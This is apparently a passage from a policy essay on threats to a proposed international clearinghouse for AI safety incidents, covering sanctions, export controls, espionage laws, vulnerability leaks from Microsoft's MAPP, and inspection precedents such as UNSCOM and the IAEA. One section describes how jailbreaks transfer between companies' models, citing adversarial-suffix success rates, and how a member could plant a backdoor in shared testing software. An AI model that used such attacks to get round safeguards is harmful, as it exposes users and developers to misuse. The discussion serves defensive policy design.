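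US sanctions were the main concern when the International Criminal Court's 125 members opened their annual meeting on 30 November. The members hoped to agree on who should lead talks with Washington, but diplomats expected no agreement on reforms that might satisfy it (van den Berg, 2026, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*).

### Sanctions on staff

Governments sanction individuals before they sanction an institution because individual sanctions are easier to impose and their burden is harder to share. By August 2026 the United States had sanctioned 13 judges and officials of the International Criminal Court. The latest two were its president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye of Senegal, according to AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026). Seye's inclusion matters for a clearinghouse because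 it shows that a government may target the people who do the casework as well as the leaders who sign the decisions.

Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who is under US sanctions, told Le Monde in 2025 that American companies such as Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts. He also said that a hotel booking in France was cancelled within hours because he had made it through an American website. He lived and worked in Europe and had broken no European law. Three of the court's judges are suing the US government, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. A lawsuit takes years, so a clearinghouse analyst with a mortgage might prefer to avoid a file on an American company rather than risk similar sanctions.

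A host can also use sanctions. In July 2025 the United States sanctioned Francesca Albanese, an Italian lawyer who reports to the UN on human rights in the Palestinian territories, accusing her of bias and of helping the ICC. The 1947 agreement entitled her to travel to New York, but she presented her report to the General Assembly that October by video from South Africa. The UN protested that its experts have immunity for what they say and write in their work, but that immunity does not stop a bank from closing an expert's account.

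Russia has also pressed the court from outside. It put Karim Khan on its wanted list in 2023, after the court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin, and in December 2025 a Moscow court sentenced Khan in absentia to 15 years in prison. This has affected his daily life much less than the American measures, because few people outside Russia need a Russian bank or email provider. But he and other convicted officials must now consider which countries might hand them over to Russia.

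China has shown a similar reach in AI. Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and sold itself to Meta that December for $2 billion. Beijing ordered the companies to undo the sale in April 2026, and Manus' Singaporean status did not protect it because it still had operations in China, according to *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026). Ang also reports that in June the US government barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Mythos model. Either government could probably stop its own laboratories from dealing with a clearinghouse in Singapore, or anywhere else, without the host's consent.

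### Private bodies and American export rules

A private clearinghouse would also have to follow its host's export controls. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List, which meant that others needed a licence to send Huawei controlled American technology. Three technical bodies legally based in the United States reacted quite differently.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society in New York that publishes many of the field's leading journals, told its editors within two weeks that Huawei employees could no longer review papers. Chinese scientists protested, some resigned from its boards, and the China Computer Federation suspended contacts with part of it. The IEEE then asked the Commerce Department, which said Huawei employees could review papers, and lifted the restriction after a few days. Nobody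 in government had ordered the restriction; the IEEE's lawyers had read the rule more strictly than the department did. Chinese members still remember the episode as American exclusion.

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) is the closest of the three to a clearinghouse. Its members are the emergency teams of companies and governments, which exchange confidential warnings about attacks and software flaws. FIRST suspended Huawei in September 2019, saying it had found no way to keep the company as a member without breaking American export rules. Telephone networks around the world used Huawei's equipment, so the suspension also affected its customers, many of them in countries friendly to Washington, because their supplier would learn of some dangers later.

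The RISC-V Foundation maintains a free design standard for computer chips, and its members include American and Chinese companies. American rules did not restrict it, but members worried that they might one day. In 2019 it decided to leave the United States, and in 2020 it re-established itself as a Swiss association. Some American legislators criticised the move, and in 2023 a group of them asked the government to stop American companies from working on RISC-V with China. Moving to Switzerland could not prevent such a ban, because the American members would remain subject to American law.

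The legal difference between these bodies is mainly that RISC-V publishes its standard, and American export rules generally don't cover published information. The rules could apply to FIRST's warnings, which are valuable because they are confidential, and most of a clearinghouse's files would be confidential too. The United States also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country, so a private clearinghouse in Washington might need a licence before its own Chinese analyst could open a report. A treaty body would have a strong argument that such rules cannot apply inside its offices, but the American laboratory sending the report would still have to obey them.

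### Police and the duty to protect

Headquarters agreements are strictest about the use of force. The host must keep its own police out of the premises and protect them from intruders. A private body has no such protection. In May 2015 Swiss prosecutors investigating suspected corruption lawfully seized documents and data at the Zurich headquarters of FIFA, the world football federation, which is an association under Swiss law. A prosecutor looking for evidence against one AI company might likewise seize all the other companies' reports from a private clearinghouse.

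Governments have sometimes ignored the protections that UN bodies have. In September 2021, during the war in Tigray, Ethiopia, which hosts the UN's Economic Commission for Africa, gave seven senior UN officials 72 hours to leave the country, accusing them of meddling in its affairs. The secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Security Council that Ethiopia had no right to expel them, because states may declare another state's diplomats unwelcome but not UN officials. The officials left anyway. In November, police in Addis Ababa detained more than a dozen of the UN's Ethiopian employees. Local staff are the easiest to target because no foreign embassy will ask about them.

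Israel's treatment of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, has gone further. Israel accused the agency of employing people who took part in the Hamas attack of October 2023, and the UN dismissed nine employees after an investigation found they might have been involved. In May 2024 Israeli residents set fire to the grounds of the agency's headquarters in East Jerusalem while staff were inside. Israeli police entered the compound in December 2025 and raised an Israeli flag, and bulldozers demolished buildings there the next month. Israel said the police were collecting unpaid taxes and argued that the site had lost its protection. The UN replied that its premises remain inviolable. The case is unusual because most states regard East Jerusalem as occupied territory and do not recognize Israeli sovereignty there. But it shows that inviolability does not physically stop a government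 that rejects it and has police on the spot.

A host can also harm an organisation by failing to warn it about spies. No treaty can force an intelligence service to give such a warning, and the organisation rarely finds out when one was withheld. The Swiss service kept quiet for decades about Crypto AG, whereas the Dutch services protected both the OPCW and the ICC. In early 2022 the United States expelled 12 members of Russia's mission to the UN and sought the departure of a Russian employee of the Secretariat, accusing them all of espionage. Russia called this a breach of the 1947 agreement, but the agreement allows the host to remove people who abuse their right of residence through activities outside their official duties. The UN could not check the accusations because the host held the evidence. An organisation without its own sources therefore cannot always tell whether an expulsion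 protects it or puts pressure on it.

### What four hosts punish

Hosts also criminalize different kinds of spying. Suppose an agent of one state secretly pays a clearinghouse analyst for test results from a company in another state, and the results contain nothing about the host country.

In the Netherlands, a prosecutor would have a fairly direct case against someone who spied on the clearinghouse. A law in force since 15 May 2025 makes it a crime to act secretly for a foreign power, or to give it information, while knowing that this could endanger interests such as the security of the Dutch state and its allies, of international organisations, or of advanced technologies. The information need not be a state secret, whereas earlier Dutch espionage offences mainly covered state secrets and company secrets. The maximum sentence is normally eight years, and 12 in the most serious cases.

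Austria hosts the IAEA and has long had a reputation as a comfortable place for spies, partly because its criminal code defines the main offence as running or supporting a secret intelligence service "to the detriment of Austria". A defence lawyer could argue that an agent who spied on the clearinghouse had done no harm to Austria. In March 2024, police arrested Egisto Ott, a former Austrian intelligence officer accused of passing information to Russia. The justice minister, Alma Zadić, then proposed extending the offence to spying on international organisations in the country. Founders considering Vienna should check how much of that proposal parliament has enacted and whether it would cover a body with no treaty.

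Swiss law is broader than the traditional Austrian wording. It criminalises political intelligence work for a foreign state that disadvantages Switzerland or its citizens, residents or organisations. A prosecutor would have to show that this covers an international body in Geneva or the people in it, which seems arguable. But the government must authorise prosecutions for political offences and may refuse in order to protect the country's interests. If the agent worked for a large trading partner, ministers would have to decide whether protecting the clearinghouse's secrets was worth a quarrel. Another article of the Swiss code forbids anyone to carry out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission, so foreign investigators would need permission to collect evidence from the clearinghouse's staff there.

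Singapore has concentrated on covert influence. Its Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act, passed in 2021, punishes secret online activity that is carried out for a foreign government and harms Singapore's public interest. It also lets the authorities order disclosures or place special duties on people and organisations they consider politically significant. The Official Secrets Act chiefly protects the government's own information. Neither law fits the paid analyst well, though Singapore's strict bribery laws would. The interference law might also affect the clearinghouse itself, because the authorities could ask about the funding of a private body that took money from foreign governments and advised on Singapore's AI policy. Singapore can also act without a trial. In 2017 it expelled Huang Jing, a Chinese-born American professor, calling him an agent of influence for a foreign country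 that it did not name.

These statutes matter more for the people who help intelligence officers than for the officers themselves. An officer with a diplomatic passport will usually go home whatever the law, as the four Russians outside the OPCW did. An analyst who took money, or a landlord or local cloud company technician who helped, can go to prison. Hacking and bribery are crimes in all four countries, even where the espionage law has gaps. But a security service with no espionage offence to investigate may have weaker grounds for tapping a telephone, and may never find out that the analyst was taking bribes. The analyst may also have immunity for official acts, and the clearinghouse would then have to decide quickly whether to waive it.

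## Members who misuse what the body gives them

A clearinghouse would mainly hand out warnings, and some lawful recipients may want to attack the systems the warnings describe. Members could misuse what they receive or have access to without breaking into anything. A company could pass an alert to its government's hackers, and a government could lend the clearinghouse experts and equipment and use them to collect information for itself.

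### Microsoft's early warnings

The closest working analogue is the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which began in 2008. Microsoft publishes fixes for its software on the second Tuesday of each month. Hackers study the fixes to find out what was wrong, then attack customers who have not installed them. MAPP gives security companies details of the flaws in advance, so their products can protect customers until the fixes are installed. The details sometimes include proof-of-concept code, a short program that demonstrates the flaw. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not sell attack tools.

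The only leak that Microsoft has publicly attributed to a member dates from 2012. On 13 March, Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in Windows. Two days later it found code online that could crash unrepaired computers and appeared to match what MAPP members had received, according to Microsoft's *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* (2012). The researcher who had discovered the flaw recognised his own code, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*. In May Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese network security company, for breaching its agreement. *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012), which announced the expulsion, did not give the evidence or say whether the breach was deliberate.

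Attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers in early 2021 raised suspicions of a second leak. Microsoft blamed the attacks on a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls Hafnium. The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had sent some MAPP members proof-of-concept code on 23 February. According to SecurityWeek's summary of the report, a much larger wave of attacks began on about 28 February, using some tools that resembled this code. Microsoft published its fixes on 2 March, a week earlier than planned. Bloomberg, in an article carried by TechCentral, reported that Microsoft's inquiry had focused on at least two Chinese companies and that the attacks had compromised more than 60,000 systems. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed all online attacks and asked the media to avoid "groundless speculation".

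But the first attacks began in early January, weeks before any notice to members, so the hackers already knew about the flaws. In *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack*, the security expert Schneier (2021) quotes the computer scientist Nick Weaver's view that the hackers either knew a fix was coming or guessed. A leak could explain both the rush at the end of February and the resemblance between the tools, but Microsoft never announced that it had found one. According to Gizmodo, it had seen "no indications" of a leak from inside the company.

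In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to breach more than 400 government agencies and companies. The flaws affected only servers that customers run themselves, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025). Microsoft blamed two groups that it links to the Chinese state and a third based in China. Microsoft had notified MAPP members of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and it saw the first attempted attacks on 7 July, the day before it published a fix. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro, whose contest had brought the flaws to light, thought the "likeliest scenario" was that a MAPP member had used the notices to build the attack, according to Business Day's *Microsoft probes potential leak in SharePoint hack* (2025).

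There were other possible sources. A Vietnamese researcher had demonstrated the flaw at that contest in Berlin in May, so other hackers knew there was something to look for. ProPublica found from screenshots of Microsoft's internal systems that engineers in China maintained SharePoint for the company. The July fix was also incomplete, so later attackers could have learned from it without any advance notice. Asked what the inquiry had found, the Microsoft spokesman David Cuddy said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause", according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal (2025). Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* (2025) nevertheless stated that the company had "evidently" found leaks.

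Microsoft did not name a culprit, but from July 2025 it stopped giving proof-of-concept code to members in countries, including China, where companies must report flaws to the government. Under its current rules, these members get general information six hours before the fixes are released, while other members get guidance 24 hours ahead, or five days ahead if they have a good record. Cuddy said Microsoft was aware of the potential for abuse and took steps to prevent it. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the details, called for dialogue and cooperation on cybersecurity, and objected to "smears" against China.

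Microsoft had kept Chinese members for years despite its suspicions. They protect many Windows users in China and report attacks that Microsoft might not otherwise see. Adam Kozy, a consultant on Chinese hacking, still thought their membership was useful because it shows the United States what China can do, but he complained that nobody had looked hard enough at which members behaved responsibly. According to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025), China provides less than 2 per cent of Microsoft's revenue but accounted for 19 of about 100 members. Twelve of the 19 had agreements to supply flaws to a database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service.

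Microsoft's rule treats every company with a reporting duty alike, including those it has never suspected of anything. That is unfair to some of them, but it is fairer than a ban by nationality, and Microsoft could apply it without proving a leak. A clearinghouse would find such a rule harder to adopt, because the rule would exclude one of the two countries the clearinghouse most needs.

### Duties to tell a government

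China's reporting rule took effect in September 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to the lawyers Duan and Xie (2021) in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. They write that a company that fails to report, and then refuses to correct the failure, risks a fine of up to 500,000 yuan. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, describes the same two-day duty for organisations that run networks.

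The ministry must pass the reports to the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. In *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found that the team shares its own database with partners that include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security. They showed from rules and membership lists that state security has access, but they inferred, reasonably, that it uses the flaws for attacks. Leaked chat records from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, mention a request to the police ministry for flaws that researchers had found at a Chinese hacking contest, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

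It is less clear whether the duty covers a flaw in somebody else's product, which is what a MAPP notice describes. Duan and Xie list such reports as encouraged, not required. But in late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used software component, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not told the government promptly. Other Chinese companies almost certainly understood that they were expected to report such flaws too.

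The risk also depends on how early members learn of a flaw. A member told 24 hours before the fix could comply with a two-day reporting rule after the fix was released. But if the rule covered MAPP notices, a Chinese company that received the first SharePoint notice on 24 June would have had to report it by 26 June, 12 days before the fix. Nobody has published which members received that notice.

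American law has no general duty like this, and Cary and Del Rosso contrast China's system with voluntary reporting in the United States. But the American government has other ways to learn about flaws. In June 2013 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft told American intelligence agencies about flaws in its software before it published the fixes. Microsoft said this gave the government an early start on protecting itself. The agencies could also use the information to attack foreign computers, and Microsoft could not know how they used it.

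American companies can also receive secret orders. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has allowed the government to compel communications providers to help it collect foreigners' messages, while forbidding them to tell customers. The government could use such an order to collect a clearinghouse's email. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require AI developers to report the results of their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, but a later president could issue a similar one.

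The United States also keeps secret some of the software flaws its agencies find, after an internal review of whether to tell the manufacturer. The NSA used one Windows flaw for about five years. The tool that exploited the flaw then leaked, and criminals used it in the May 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren 2025) describes an Atlantic Council report that urges Washington to strengthen its supply of unpublished flaws.

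China's duty is broader because it applies automatically to every company in its scope. American companies can challenge orders in court and often choose whether to cooperate, though a foreign laboratory cannot see what they chose. Other governments are also adopting deadlines. From September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is set to require manufacturers to report, within 24 hours, flaws that attackers are already using. This is narrower than China's rule, which also covers flaws that nobody has yet exploited. A clearinghouse that wanted to limit what it sent to companies with reporting duties would have to decide whether to include European companies in that limit.

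These laws may soon cover attacks on AI safeguards, which many AI companies' flaw-reporting policies still leave out. In December 2025 a Chinese state research institute opened a database of flaws in AI products under the industry ministry's guidance, according to Webull. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) defines AI security vulnerabilities to include attacks "designed to circumvent or degrade" a system's safety mechanisms.

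Suppose China's rule does cover jailbreaks, and a clearinghouse tells a laboratory in Hangzhou that a new one works on its model. The laboratory would have to report the flaw to the ministry within two days, and the ministry might then hold an attack that also worked on American models. The rule could also block reports from China to the clearinghouse. According to Duan and Xie, people who look for flaws may not give unpublished ones to anyone overseas except the product's maker. A Chinese researcher could then tell OpenAI about a flaw in an OpenAI model but could not tell the clearinghouse unless Beijing made an exception.

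### When the warning is itself an attack

Working jailbreaks are the easiest of the clearinghouse's five kinds of content to turn against other members. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, because developers train them on similar text and with similar methods, whereas an ordinary software flaw affects one product, whose maker decides when to publish the fix.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) used a computer search to find strings of text that made small open models comply with harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models whose workings they could not see. The attacks succeeded about 66 per cent of the time on Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2 per cent on Anthropic's Claude 2. Those models are long out of date and defences have improved, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's models.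 But because an attack can affect models so differently, a clearinghouse would have to test which members' models a new attack affects.

Companies affected by the same jailbreak will fix it at different times. One might block it in a day by filtering what users type, while another needs three weeks to retrain its model, and an open-weight model can't be fixed once it is released. If the clearinghouse sends every company the working attack at once, staff at the fastest company will be able to use it against the slowest after fixing their own model. If it waits until the slowest has a fix before sending it to the others, they remain exposed to anyone who has found the attack independently.

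An invented example shows when a warning is worth the risk of a leak. Suppose criminals have a 1 per cent chance each day of finding the attack on their own, and laboratories without a warning would take 60 days to block it. Criminals would then have about a 45 per cent chance of finding it first. A warning that cut the delay to ten days would lower that chance to about 10 per cent. Even if any leak reached criminals immediately, the warning would reduce the overall risk as long as its chance of leaking was below about 40 per cent.

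If the laboratories would have blocked the attack within 15 days anyway, a warning that saves five days would do more harm than good once its chance of leaking exceeded about 5 per cent. The clearinghouse should therefore send warnings quickly about attacks that laboratories would probably miss and be slower to describe those they are close to blocking, though it will often have to guess which kind it is dealing with.

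The clearinghouse could reduce the danger by testing the attack on members' released models and telling each company only the results for its own. An affected company would still have a working attack to try on others, but companies whose models resisted it would learn nothing they could misuse. The tests would take money and staff, and companies would have to allow them, since their terms of use normally forbid attempts to get around safeguards.

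Sharing information earlier gives everyone more time to use it, including those who would misuse it. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes that companies report early signs of dangerous abilities before a model's release. National AI safety institutes would receive the reports, protect them more strictly as the danger grew, and exchange them only with institutes that could protect them equally well. That would limit theft, but an institute that protects the reports well may still belong to a government that wants to misuse them.

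Members can also do harm through what they contribute. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that a partner could build a backdoor, or hidden means of access, into jointly built infrastructure. A member that gave a clearinghouse free testing software could use it to gain access to every laboratory that ran it.

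### American intelligence and the inspectors in Iraq

The United States did something close to this in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and much of its equipment, including an American U-2 spy plane. Iraq hid weapons and documents, so UNSCOM needed help from intelligence services. From 1996, some of its inspectors intercepted the radio traffic of the Iraqi security units it suspected of moving the hidden material.

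Iraq had long complained that the inspectors were spies, and in November 1997 it expelled the Americans among them. Other governments mostly treated the complaint as an excuse. On 6 January 1999, The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to collect intelligence for itself. The next day, unnamed American officials told The New York Times that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams.

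The most serious report came in March 1999, when The Washington Post described a separate operation that UNSCOM's leaders had not known about. UNSCOM had installed cameras at Iraqi factories that sent pictures to Baghdad through relay towers. According to the Post, American technicians who worked on the system had hidden equipment in it that picked up Iraqi military communications, most of which had nothing to do with banned weapons. The newspaper relied on US government employees and classified documents.

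Publicly, Washington said only that it had helped UNSCOM at UNSCOM's request, and denied using it to undermine Iraq's government. UNSCOM's head, the Australian Richard Butler, denied that it had spied for anyone. Scott Ritter, an American who led many of the most intrusive inspections before he resigned in August 1998, said that the United States had taken over the eavesdropping and passed little of the intelligence back to UNSCOM. Butler's predecessor, the Swede Rolf Ekéus, told Swedish radio in 2002 that the United States and other Security Council members had tried to use inspections to learn about Iraq's security services, its conventional forces and Saddam Hussein's movements. Washington never published an account, but the core of the story is fairly well established because two former insiders and unnamed officials confirmed parts of it.

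The reports made it almost impossible for UNSCOM to return to Iraq, though they did not end its inspections. Iraq had stopped cooperating in October 1998, and UNSCOM's staff left in December, just before American and British planes bombed the country. Russia, China and France already distrusted Butler, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new inspectorate, which employed its own staff instead of borrowing them. Hans Blix, who led it, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give any in return.

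Inspectors did not return until November 2002, almost four years after UNSCOM had left. In the meantime, the United States lacked the best source of evidence about Iraqi weapons, and after invading in 2003 it found that the stockpiles it had feared did not exist. Inspections might have ended even without the spying, since Iraq had its own reasons to obstruct them. But a secret operation that yielded useful military intelligence for a few years helped discredit the body that could have corrected the larger mistake about Iraq's stockpiles.

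A member that lends a clearinghouse its technicians could do the same, and the director might learn of it from a newspaper.

### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards obligations. The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and killing nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June. Iranian officials said the IAEA's reporting had given Israel a pretext for the attack, and some accused the agency of giving Israel scientists' names.

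The evidence came from Iranian intelligence, which announced that month that it had obtained a large collection of secret Israeli files. Iranian media published documents that they said showed the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, cooperating closely with Israel, and the agency giving Israel names. No independent expert has publicly authenticated the documents. Israel had other ways to identify scientists. In 2018 it had stolen a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse. The Security Council had also publicly named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist, in a 2007 sanctions list, 13 years before his assassination.

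That does not rule out a leak from the IAEA. An inspector might have leaked information without Grossi's knowledge, or an intelligence service might have broken into the agency's systems. Grossi rejected the accusations and told CBS that nobody could believe an IAEA report had caused the war. In May 2025 the agency said it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents, although it did not publish that evidence either.

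The accusation had consequences anyway. Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation, the president signed the law on 2 July, and the remaining inspectors left two days later. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume. UN sanctions then returned at the request of Britain, France and Germany, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over in November after the board demanded information about its enriched uranium. By then, inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites but not to the three enrichment and conversion sites that the United States had bombed. The IAEA could not verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade.

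Iran had several reasons to keep inspectors out, including anger at the bombing and probably a wish to hide what was left. It also cited an alleged leak, an accusation that was easy to make and let the government present the decision as self-defence. Inspectors lost access in both Iraq and Iran, although Iraq's 1997 complaint was at least partly true and Iran's remains unproved.

An AI laboratory that regretted joining a clearinghouse could make a similar accusation after any attack on its models. It could cite a genuine alert that other members had received a few days earlier, so it would not need to forge a document. To defend itself, the clearinghouse would want to show who had opened the alert and when, but those records would reveal which rivals had been studying the laboratory's weaknesses.

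## Protections, what they cost and where they fail

A clearinghouse that could clear itself of blame for a leak only by publishing its access records would face a small version of what the political scientists Carnegie and Carson call the disclosure dilemma. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, they use "adaptation cost" for the harm to a secret's owner when others learn the secret and change their behaviour. Published intelligence can show a target which telephone to stop using or which informant to arrest. The United States faced the dilemma in 1978, when it had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries act, but they kept quiet.

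The same problem arises with commercial secrets. In a trade dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to hand over its shipbuilders' cost figures because competitors might use them. The judges needed the figures, and nobody could tell whether South Korea was protecting its firms or hiding evidence.

Carnegie and Carson think that removing the sensitive details and sharing only the conclusion usually fails, partly because the details make a disclosure usable. Peacekeepers who hear only that one side has broken a ceasefire cannot check the claim or look for more evidence. The government making the claim also tends to have a stake in it, so others suspect manipulation. If Washington announced that a Shanghai laboratory's model was dangerous and gave no evidence, few people in Beijing would believe it. An international organisation can receive the details in confidence,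 check them and publish a conclusion. To do this, it must be able to protect what it receives and have a reputation for unbiased technical judgement.

There is some evidence that better protection leads states to share more. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, compiled data on intelligence given to the IAEA and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. As the agency became better at protecting intelligence, members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. But the effect of better secrecy is hard to separate from the effects of other changes at about the same time. The discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991 alarmed governments, the Cold War ended, and from 1997 a new type of agreement gave inspectors wider access.

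Carnegie and Carson also interviewed practitioners, who said leaks of sensitive information were rare at the organisations in the study. People who run a secrecy system have reason to say this, and they cannot count thefts they never noticed. A more candid interviewee said members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems. Members used the systems anyway, because the systems still kept the information from most other states. A clearinghouse could therefore be useful even if it leaked some information, as long as members thought the benefits exceeded the likely losses.

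The comparison with the IAEA is imperfect, though, because a state that gives the agency intelligence usually wants to expose a rival, whereas an AI laboratory that reports its own failure exposes itself and gains only if other laboratories report theirs. Stronger confidentiality would reduce the harm from reporting but would not ensure that others reciprocate. Contributors would also still choose what to hand over, which Carnegie and Carson warn gives well-informed states a quiet form of influence.

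### How the IAEA and the OPCW keep secrets

The chemical weapons treaty has an annex on confidentiality. The OPCW sorts sensitive information into three levels, "restricted", "protected" and "highly protected", and gives employees access only to what their work requires. Staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. As far as possible, the OPCW stores information in a form that does not identify the factory, and plans or photographs that inspectors need only at one site may stay locked up there. The IAEA's newer agreements with states similarly require a confidentiality system that covers handling, staff contracts and suspected breaches, and the agency's board must approve and periodically review it.

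If an OPCW employee reveals a secret, the director-general investigates and can discipline the employee. In serious cases the director-general may waive the person's immunity so that a national court can try them. A separate commission settles disputes between a member state and the organisation over breaches. But under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff. A chemical company that lost a formula to a dishonest inspector might see the inspector punished but could not claim compensation from the OPCW. AI laboratories would probably ask for better terms, and a clearinghouse that accepted liability would need insurance or a large reserve.

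Both treaties let states refuse individual inspectors. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a state has 30 days to reject a name on the list of proposed inspectors. It can also object later, but not to an inspector on a team whose visit the OPCW has already announced. The IAEA needs a state's consent to each inspector, and if the state withdraws its consent, the IAEA must consult it again. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the IAEA's director general can take the matter to the board.

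The right of refusal protects a state from an inspector it believes is a spy, but a state can also use it to remove inspectors who are good at their jobs. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several inspectors, about a third of the agency's most experienced group for the country. Iran blamed Western governments for politicising the agency. Grossi called the step disproportionate and unprecedented but acknowledged that the agreement permitted it. Under an American law of 1998, the president must weigh any risk to national security or the country's economic well-being when deciding whether to object to a chemical weapons inspector. If American laboratories refused all Chinese evaluators and Chinese laboratories refused all Americans, a clearinghouse would have to rely on third countries for its visits and do without many of the best experts. The founders could limit the share of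 the list that each member may refuse.

The rules are weakest once information leaves the secretariat. The IAEA's reports on Iran go to member states as restricted documents and usually reach news agencies the same day. In November 2012 the Associated Press published a graph that it said came from an Iranian study of nuclear explosions. Officials from a country critical of Iran had given it to the agency's reporters, and physicists soon found an error in it. That country may have had its own copy, and the IAEA's secrecy rules cannot stop a government from leaking information it contributed.

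A few weeks later, Hibbs (2012) complained in *Intel Inside* that specialists had been quietly changing the agency's inspection system without explaining the changes even to its members. The system had come to depend more on information from outsiders. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) accepts that sharing intelligence creates risks for the agencies that give it and the organisations that receive it, but considers sharing critical to checking arms control agreements. Some suppliers of intelligence remain unconvinced. An essay from the Washington Institute, an American think tank, argues for an intelligence unit inside the IAEA but predicts that intelligence officials will worry about protecting their sources and methods.

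Everyday habits probably matter as much as treaty rules. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, sorts information into six levels and gives each unreleased model an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its answers (METR, 2026). New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. They also learn not to put secrets in calendar entries, which may appear on a meeting room's display. Nor should they confirm that METR has no access to a particular model, because a refusal to comment on another model would then suggest that METR does have access to that one. A clearinghouse could copy all these practices cheaply.

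### Holding less

The clearinghouse can limit what an intruder steals by deleting reports quickly. If it received 200 detailed reports a year and kept each for five years, it would hold about 1,000. If it deleted each after 30 days, it would hold about 16. An intruder would also see any reports that arrived while they were in the system. The hackers who broke into the International Committee of the Red Cross in November 2021 went undetected for about 70 days. In that time, an intruder at the clearinghouse would see about 38 new reports, so they would get about 55 in total with 30-day deletion and nearly 1,040 with five-year retention.

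If the clearinghouse deletes reports soon after receiving them, staff may be unable to match new attacks with earlier ones. For example, if one laboratory reported an attack in January and another reported the same attack in June, the January report would already be gone. Staff could keep a short coded fingerprint of each attack and delete the rest, but an analyst who realised a year later that an old incident was more serious than it looked would not have the details needed to re-examine it.

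The clearinghouse could also leave the technical details out of its alerts to keep members from turning a warning into an attack. But, as with bare conclusions, a security team may not take a profitable service offline because of a two-line message. A reasonable compromise is to send the brief alert to everyone and the details only to companies whose models are affected, though the other companies will wonder what was withheld.

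Experts can examine the most sensitive material where it is held. The IAEA has long let a state ask the agency to examine particularly sensitive design information on the state's own premises, so the documents never go to Vienna.

In AI, the most developed example is METR's work at Anthropic. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot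 veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove some information.

The first results appeared on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So evaluators who work inside a company can disagree with it in public, at least on a point like this one.

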